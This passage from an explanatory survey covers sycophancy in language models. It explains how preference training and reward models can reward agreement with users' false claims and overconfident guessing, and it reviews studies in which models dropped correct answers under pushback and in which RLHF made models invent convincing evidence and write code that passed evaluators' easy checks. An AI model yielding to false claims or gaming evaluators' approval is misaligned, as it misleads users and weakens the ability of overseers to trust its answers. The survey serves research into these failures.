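# How training rewards push language models to agree with users' false claims, and how far training can undo it

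## User pressure, sycophancy and how assistants are trained

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with a false claim that a user has stated or implied. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia might still agree with a user who says it is Sydney. Researchers have recorded similar behaviour in mathematics, medicine and literature, and many trace it to how developers turn a language model into an assistant. People compare answers, training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer, and they may prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour this explains and whether further training can remove it.

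### What the word covers

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, partly reflect that meaning by defining sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Their definition assumes a cause that later researchers argue about. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers, treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, which is safer because it assumes nothing about motive.

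Sycophancy also differs from ignorance. A model that never learned Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" to everyone is wrong but not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward the cue, and accuracy suffers. The ignorant model doesn't meet the second condition, because its answer is the same with or without the cue. Here, a model "knows" that the capital is Canberra if it gives that answer when the user isn't pressuring it.

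Researchers have also tested whether models agree with users' opinions, which have no answer key. Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote a widely used set of such tests in 2022, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) draws on its questions about philosophy, politics and research on language processing. Other tests concern the user's own conduct. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, includes posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. *SyPS* (2026) uses the posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong, and counts a model as sycophantic if it says they did nothing wrong. The forum's judgments are a weaker standard than the facts used to check claims about geography.

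A model that shows one of these behaviours does not necessarily show the others. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Resisting a false fact and withholding undeserved comfort are probably separate skills, because if both benchmarks measured a single trait, at least one would have to be badly wrong. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but agreement between pairs of experts on which behaviours count as sycophantic was poor. The behaviour they rated most clearly sycophantic was changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. The term is therefore best supported in its narrow, factual sense, and flattery or approval of someone's conduct is better called by its own name.

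Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this research neglects how people perceive the answers. That is a serious gap in studying flattery, but it matters less for factual questions, such as a country's capital, because anyone can look up whether the model was wrong.

### Forms of user pressure

User pressure is anything in a conversation that pushes toward an answer without giving evidence for it. The mildest form is a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm really not sure." Sharma and colleagues tested this wording on five assistants from 2023 and found that a wrong suggestion could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2.

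In a challenge, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and names no alternative. In the same study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after such a challenge. The study counted these admissions separately from switches to a false answer, which are a more serious failure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which challenges of this kind made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items. The range is wide because models and wordings differ.

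Some users presuppose a false claim instead of asserting it, as in "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" A model that supplies reasons has endorsed the premise. Sharma and colleagues tested false premises with 300 prompts that asked for analyses of 15 famous poems but attributed them to the wrong poets. One prompt credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often repeated the wrong attribution in their analyses. The experimenters used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked, so ignorance cannot explain the result.

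In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to play a user who presses a point over five messages and adapts to each reply. Such insistence may matter in real use. According to Anthropic figures reported by Ye and colleagues, Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with user pushback and 9% in those without. The comparison is observational, so the pushback may not have caused the difference. Topics that provoke argument may also be topics on which models yield more.

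A model is sometimes right to change its answer. If the user supplies the text of an Australian statute, for example, the model should take it into account. Pulipaka and colleagues score responses to pressure and to new evidence under separate rules. One requires the model to hold its position against insistence, distress or status, and the other requires it to revise when new facts warrant revision. But pressure and evidence can overlap. A professor's bare assertion is a form of pressure, but it is also weak evidence, because professors are right more often than strangers. One proposal, which Ye and colleagues attribute to Atwell and colleagues (2025), measures sycophancy by how much further a model moves toward the user's view than an ideally rational reasoner would on the same evidence. This measure is hard to apply because it requires determining how far the ideal reasoner would move.

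Whether a model agrees with a claim also depends on where the claim appears in the conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi presented counterarguments either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the arguments they opposed. Models endorsed the counterarguments more often as follow-ups, which is hard to explain by the arguments' persuasiveness alone.

### How researchers measure it

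The basic method is to ask the same question with and without pressure. Yao and colleagues present each multiple-choice question first alone, then with an added line such as "I think the answer is B." They also include a control line that only mentions an option, since a model might be more likely to choose any letter that has just appeared. When the user instead challenges the model's answer, the control is a neutral second message asking for the final answer.

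The cleanest measure of how often a model abandons correct answers uses only the questions it first answered correctly, because the others give it no correct answer to abandon. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual terms, "regressive" for a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one and "progressive" for a change from an incorrect answer to a correct one. Only regressive changes are sycophancy in the narrow sense.

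Two invented models show how much depends on the denominator. Each answers 100 questions, and then a user pushes back on every answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are correct | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong answers put right | 22 | 2 |
| All changes, out of 100 questions | 40% | 20% |
| Regressive changes, out of 100 questions | 18% | 18% |
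| Regressive changes, out of correct first answers | 30% | 20% |

Depending on the row, Model A looks twice as sycophantic as Model B, equally sycophantic, or 1.5 times as sycophantic. Only the last row gives the chance that a user can talk the model out of a correct answer.

Fanous and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. This figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one ("progressive", 43.52%) as well as changes from right to wrong ("regressive", 14.66%), so in about three quarters of the sycophantic cases the model moved to the right answer. These percentages are of all 15,345 usable responses, including those where the first answer was already wrong, so the chance that a model abandons an initially correct answer must be higher than 14.66%.

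Even a rate with the right denominator mixes two quantities: how strongly the user's claim pulls on the model, and how firmly the model held its answer before. Yao and colleagues separate them with the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. For the Australian question, the model's lead is

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{Canberra}) - \log p(\text{Sydney})$$

and the push of a sentence is the gap before it minus the gap after it. The answer can flip to Sydney only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Take a model that starts out ten times as likely to say Canberra as Sydney, which is a gap of 2.3. A push of 2 leaves Canberra slightly ahead. A second model starts at two to one, a gap of 0.7, and the same push flips it. The flip rate would call the first model more resistant, although the claim influenced both equally. Training can make a model firmer without making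 it any less responsive to users, and a falling flip rate cannot tell the two apart.

Small features of a test script also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval benchmark, found that most of the benchmark's reported difference between objections placed before the model's answer and those placed after it came from whether the objection named a target answer. Moving the instruction about output format also changed the results. The models still gave way at every strength of rebuttal, so the audit casts doubt on comparisons between sycophancy rates, but not on whether the behaviour exists.

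### How a model becomes an assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages that reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text, and its predictions are scored against the word the document contains. It can learn from correct text that Canberra is Australia's capital, but it scores equally well for predicting an error that appears in a document, or for predicting that one speaker in a dialogue will politely give way to another. The result is a base model, which continues text and hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions.

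The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. The model learns whatever behavior the examples show, whether that is telling a mistaken user that Australia's capital is Canberra or apologizing gracefully.

Preference training replaces the single model answer with a comparison. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r$. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice:

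$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Some developers use another language model as the rater. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that the assistant then inherits that model's blind spots. All of these methods train the assistant on a rater's preferences, and a rater who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may well mark down a correct answer.

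Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that checks the response, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. If the program checks for the answer "Canberra", the model earns no reward for agreeing with a user who names another city. As Wang and colleagues point out, however, RLVR rewards the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. It also has limited reach, because no program can check most of what people ask about. Not every assistant goes through all of these stages, but SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning.

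### Goodhart's law

Developers want answers that are true and useful, but they cannot measure that directly at scale, so they train on a measurable proxy, such as a rater's approval. The risk is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and each may have a counterpart when approval stands in for truth.

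Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for anything besides the goal that affects the proxy. If raters favor agreement as well as accuracy, some of the best-liked answers will be rated highly partly because they agree with the user.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for a proxy leads to cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Approval may track accuracy well among ordinary answers but fail to do so for a fluent, confident argument that Sydney is Australia's capital, if the raters never saw an argument of that kind.

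The causal variant arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal but changing the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, correct answers tend to please people, but making an answer more pleasing, say by adding an apology, does not make it correct.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure to serve its own aims. An assistant would have to pursue approval as a goal and exploit what raters cannot check. This assumes far more than the other variants do, and the exchange about Sydney can be explained without it.

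El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and that the strong form is plausibly the default. Their argument is about optimization in general and does not establish that any particular assistant has passed such a point. For sycophancy, much depends on whether raters reward agreement with their mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues found that they sometimes do.

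## What human raters and reward models prefer

### How a choice becomes a score

A reward model learns its scores by predicting raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. After each comparison, training raises the score of the answer the rater chose and lowers the score of the other. The worse the prediction, the larger the adjustment: if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 50% chance, the push is ten times as strong as if it had given it 95%. With enough comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted shares match the shares of raters who actually chose each answer. At that point

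$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees Sydney is Australia's capital to one that corrects the user. A reward model trained on these preferences would score the agreeing answer 0.41 points higher, whether those 60 raters believed it or merely liked its tone.

A model can answer a false claim in many ways, so researchers compare average rewards. The reward gap is the mean reward of answers that agree with a false claim minus the mean reward of answers that correct it. If the gap is positive, answers that agree earn more reward on average for that prompt.

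Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average. If nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the plausible answers score 0.41 above the corrections and the absurd one scores 4.6 below them, so agreement averages about 0.09 lower. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this reversal is possible at any win rate below 100%. Counting wins and averaging scores can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same raters.

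### What raters chose in existing data

Sharma and colleagues' founding study of whether raters reward agreement used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, and agreement with the beliefs the user had stated or implied. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a response, with the other features held equal.

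The regression used 23 features and correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

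This result is weaker evidence for sycophancy than it first appears, because the agreement feature covers users' true beliefs as well as their false ones, and a rater who prefers a response that agrees with a correct user has made no mistake. Holding truthfulness equal removes this problem only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which response was more truthful.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to HH-RLHF and asked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They also used Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public who compare chatbots, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgments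 of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters tended to prefer agreement, but ties were the most common result in every dataset, and raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference. Much of the preference came from cases in which the user was right. On valid factual claims, the margin in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

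The datasets differ when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Such claims are harder to check than factual ones, so these figures are only indirect evidence about sycophancy in the narrow sense. They are still evidence that human raters do not prefer agreement in general. The preference depends on who the raters are and what their instructions ask them to do.

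Raters who behave sensibly can still produce a reward model that overrates agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons while also teaching a broader link between agreement and reward. If the users in the training data are mostly right, agreement helps predict which response the rater chose. A reward model that relies on agreement will predict those choices well but score it too highly when a user makes a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

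### When the false answer is well written

Existing datasets contain few comparisons between a persuasive falsehood and a good correction, so Sharma and colleagues created some. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis" to errors about probability density, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three kinds of answer: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a paragraph that argued convincingly for the misconception.

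The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic paragraph to the bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction was a single dismissive sentence, so a preference for detail would produce much the same result as a preference for agreement. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually preferred it to the sycophantic paragraph. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it preferred the sycophantic paragraph 45% of the time.

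Crowd-workers compared the sycophantic paragraphs with the explained corrections, with five workers for each pair and 1,330 judgments in all. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers could not look anything up. They were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so the researchers expected their ratings to be more reliable than those of users judging answers to their own mistaken claims.

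The test favored the sycophantic paragraphs in several ways. The researchers told a model to deceive its readers, sampled 4,096 versions of each sycophantic paragraph and used a reward model to choose the best. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The test is therefore a better estimate of how raters respond to skillful sycophancy than of how they respond to the answers they ordinarily see.

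Some of the apparent failures in the hardest category could be cases in which the rater was right. The category includes claims such as "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", which is at least open to argument, and the researchers concede that some of their misconceptions may be true. They also measured difficulty indirectly, using the probability Claude 2 gave that each claim was true, and that probability was below 1% for 76% of the claims.

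### What public reward models score highly

The Claude 2 reward model dates from 2023 and is not public. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They drew questions from sets of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?"

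For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The three reward models scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

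Correction scored higher on the other 60% to 70% of prompts, so the study doesn't show that reward models prefer sycophancy in general. The minority of prompts where agreement scored higher still matters, because Shapira and colleagues also prove that mild optimization increases agreement wherever the gap is positive.

The size of that minority is uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have made responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so style alone could explain part of the gap. In one of their templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their sample prompts asks for the assistant's favorite color. A high score for agreement is not an error in either case. The 30% to 40% figure is the share of prompts on which agreement scored higher, and it does not measure by how much.

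Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They kept only the questions where a reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and scored the options again.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
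|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The second column shows that the DeBERTa and AllenAI models have different faults, although the first column alone would suggest a shared one. A reward model that favored agreement would almost always pick the right answer when the user had suggested it. The AllenAI model did, but the DeBERTa model did so only 60.2% of the time, even though it had got these questions right without help. Either kind of added sentence seems to have disturbed its scores, so much of its 63.3% is probably due to instability rather than a preference for agreeing with the user.

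Newer reward models are better, but even the best of the five sided with the user's error on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer. The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline on different base models, yet their rates range from 23.7% to 43.1%, so the preference data cannot fully explain the spread. The leaderboard is not a good guide to this behavior, because its leader at the time of the study, the Skywork model built on Llama, sided with the user's error more often than the one built on the larger Qwen.

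Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations, meaning a pattern that corresponds to a property such as length, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. This reduced biases related to answer length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an option in a list. It failed for agreement because they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with right ones or introducing some other drawback. This would be expected if reward models learn from data in which agreeable answers are often good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists sycophantic agreement among several correlated biases in current reward models, and warns that correcting one can redirect optimization toward another.

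In both experiments on public reward models, the user suggests an answer or challenges one. Neither experiment tested questions with a false premise. These may well be harder for a reward model to score correctly, since an answer can be detailed and relevant without correcting the error. How current reward models score such answers is an open question.

### Why raters might favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that raters reward support for the user. A rater may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still prefer the answer that spares the user embarrassment. The second, which they call self-agreement, is that raters reward answers that match their own beliefs.

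Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias, people's habit of judging from their own point of view, might lead raters to endorse answers that fit their beliefs, but it does not test this.

If raters reward agreement with false claims because they believe the claims themselves, using experts or raters who can check facts should largely fix the problem. This would help much less if raters know the claims are false but reward answers for supporting the user. Those raters need different instructions.

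The available evidence does not clearly distinguish these explanations. The difficulty effect that Sharma and colleagues found fits self-agreement, since raters are more likely to share a misconception that is hard to recognize. It also fits a third explanation, that raters had no prior view and the sycophantic paragraph persuaded them. A wish to be supportive explains the effect less well, because raters have as much reason to be kind about an easy misconception as about a hard one.

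The regression on HH-RLHF seems to suggest that raters prefer responses that support the user, because agreement with the user predicted preference even with truthfulness held equal. But the HH-RLHF instructions asked crowd-workers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, which makes it harder to separate the user's beliefs from the rater's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that raters preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The raters may have been showing tact toward a stubborn user, but in Chatbot Arena that user is usually also the voter.

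Both explanations also assume that a rater has a definite preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have none and construct an answer on the spot from available cues. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it would not average out as random noise does. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Judging facts differs from judging harm, but a rater who has never thought about whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is in a similar position and may go by an answer's fluency or tone.

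If self-agreement is a large part of the problem, it should matter who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. As an invented example, suppose 30% of people believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and every rater, whether a stranger or the user, picks the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time. When strangers rate the answers to a user who says Sydney, 34% of them choose agreement, and agreement scores 0.66 points below correction. When the users who said Sydney rate the answers themselves, 90% choose agreement, and it scores 2.2 points above correction.

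The choice of rater also affects what the reward model learns. Strangers who believe Australia's capital is Sydney would prefer that answer even when the user had correctly said Canberra, so a reward model trained on their ratings would learn a common mistake rather than deference to the user. When people rate answers to their own prompts, the winning answer tends to match what they already thought, whichever side of a question they take. A reward model can learn from this that agreement generally earns higher ratings. Under the support explanation, it could learn the same thing from strangers' ratings, and the choice of rater would matter less.

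Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no one appears to have tested it directly since. The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest margin toward agreement on invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. On contested factual claims, however, HH-RLHF had a larger margin (9.8 points) than Chatbot Arena (7.8). The datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses, any of which could produce such differences. Sharma and colleagues used only independent raters, so their experiment covers only half of the comparison. A proper test would have the author of each prompt and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

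## Why training rewards confident answers

People who know an answer usually sound surer than people who don't, so a rater who cannot check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. Confidence then becomes a second proxy for truth, distinct from agreement. A model that invents a stranger's date of birth is overconfident without agreeing with anyone, and a model can agree with a user very tentatively. The two proxies seem to conflict when a user objects to a correct answer such as "Canberra", because standing by it confidently means disagreeing with the user.

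In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same formal structure to model sycophancy and hallucination (the confident statement of a plausible falsehood). In their model, an assistant optimizes its behavior for a mistaken picture of the world in which approval and accuracy look alike. The two biases plausibly share a cause, but that doesn't make them interchangeable. Fein and colleagues could reduce reward models' bias related to expressions of uncertainty without side effects, but they couldn't do the same for the models' agreement with wrong suggestions.

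### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guessing persists because most tests reward it.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. Guessing wins at any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

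$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (Kalai and colleagues list this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 12 right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the second model ahead by 72 to 60. With the 3-point penalty, it loses 84 points for its 28 errors and finishes on −12, against 60 for the first model.

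Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

Benchmarks don't train models themselves, so the argument depends on developers favoring training methods and model versions that score well. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strongly developers do this. The connection is more direct in RLVR, which can encourage models to guess, as Wang and colleagues note. If the grading program gives no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", it creates the same incentive as the benchmarks, but during training. RLVR can therefore remove the effect of raters' preference for agreement and still reward unwarranted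 confidence.

Some false answers originate in pretraining, before training with rewards begins. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for inferring one it has rarely or never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

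But a base model can make these errors and still be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. An assistant also doesn't have to keep guessing just because its base model did. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Language models can also use their own assessment of an answer to decide whether to abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well.

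### A bonus for sounding sure

Preference training can reward confidence even when no test is involved. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a public dataset of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. In one version of the experiment, they gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair.

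They also put high confidence scores on the worse answers and low ones on the better answers. The reward models then chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores. Preferring high confidence is reasonable when the answer is good, so the preference for confident versions of the worse answers is stronger evidence of a fault. However, a worse answer is not always false, because the answers in a pair can also differ in length and tone.

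*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this bias to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers. This fits the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which an authoritative tone helped predict raters' choices. But Leng and colleagues observe that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so raters are unlikely to have directly taught the models to prefer a score of 9 to a 2. The reward models may have generalized a preference for confident wording to an unfamiliar format, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart. Changing only "probably" to "certainly" in an answer would be a more direct test.

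Leng and colleagues also tested two assistants before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer. The ratings were spread out before the training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. A reward for high confidence would produce this shift, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that reward from the effects of everything else the models learned.

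Later measurements show that overconfidence persists in newer models. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined the probabilities that Google's Gemma 3 12B assigned to the two options in questions about a city's latitude. To match those probabilities to the model's accuracy, they had to divide the scores behind them by 3.3, which lowers a raw probability of about 96% to about 73%. They did not run this test on Gemma's base model, so the result doesn't establish which training stage caused the overconfidence.

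### Errors that become more convincing

An assistant can also earn more approval by arguing better for its answers, including the wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes models more convincing to people even when the models' answers are wrong.

The reading test used long passages, each with a question and two possible answers. A model based on Llama 2 7B chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second test, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own examples. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each test and compared outputs before and after RLHF, without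 telling the evaluators which model had produced them.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model through RLHF with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who tended to check programs with a few easy examples.

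| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The reading test offered two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. The increase in that column therefore comes from the argument, not from a more plausible answer.

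The evaluators' comments suggest that RLHF made the reading model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, the model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program misled its evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before RLHF.

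Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Evaluators spent no less time on the outputs produced after RLHF, and most of them made more errors. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

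The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The models were small, and the evaluators had little time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even before RLHF, the evaluators erred on more than 40% of the reading questions, where a coin toss would err on 50%. People who can barely check the answers rely especially heavily on how good the argument sounds. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, and more time or better tools might reduce the effect.

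The word "mislead" in the title doesn't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive. A detector that almost perfectly identified deliberately planted misbehavior in a model built to write flawed code did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns against reading too much into such a failure, because a detector may not carry over from one task to another even if the model has an internal signal that something is false. The paper calls this experiment the closest prior result to its own work on invented references. It applies the same distinction between appearance and substance to references, where a reader has to check the sources to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced.

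None of these evaluators had stated a false belief, so the experiment did not measure sycophancy. But its results make sycophancy more worrying. If the same training also rewards agreement, a model could give a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital a well-argued case for that belief, with invented evidence.

### Confident at first, yielding when challenged

Kumaran and colleagues found that overconfidence makes a model stubborn, but that the same model also overreacts to disagreement. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that adviser was. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. They also varied whether they showed Gemma its first answer when it made its final choice.

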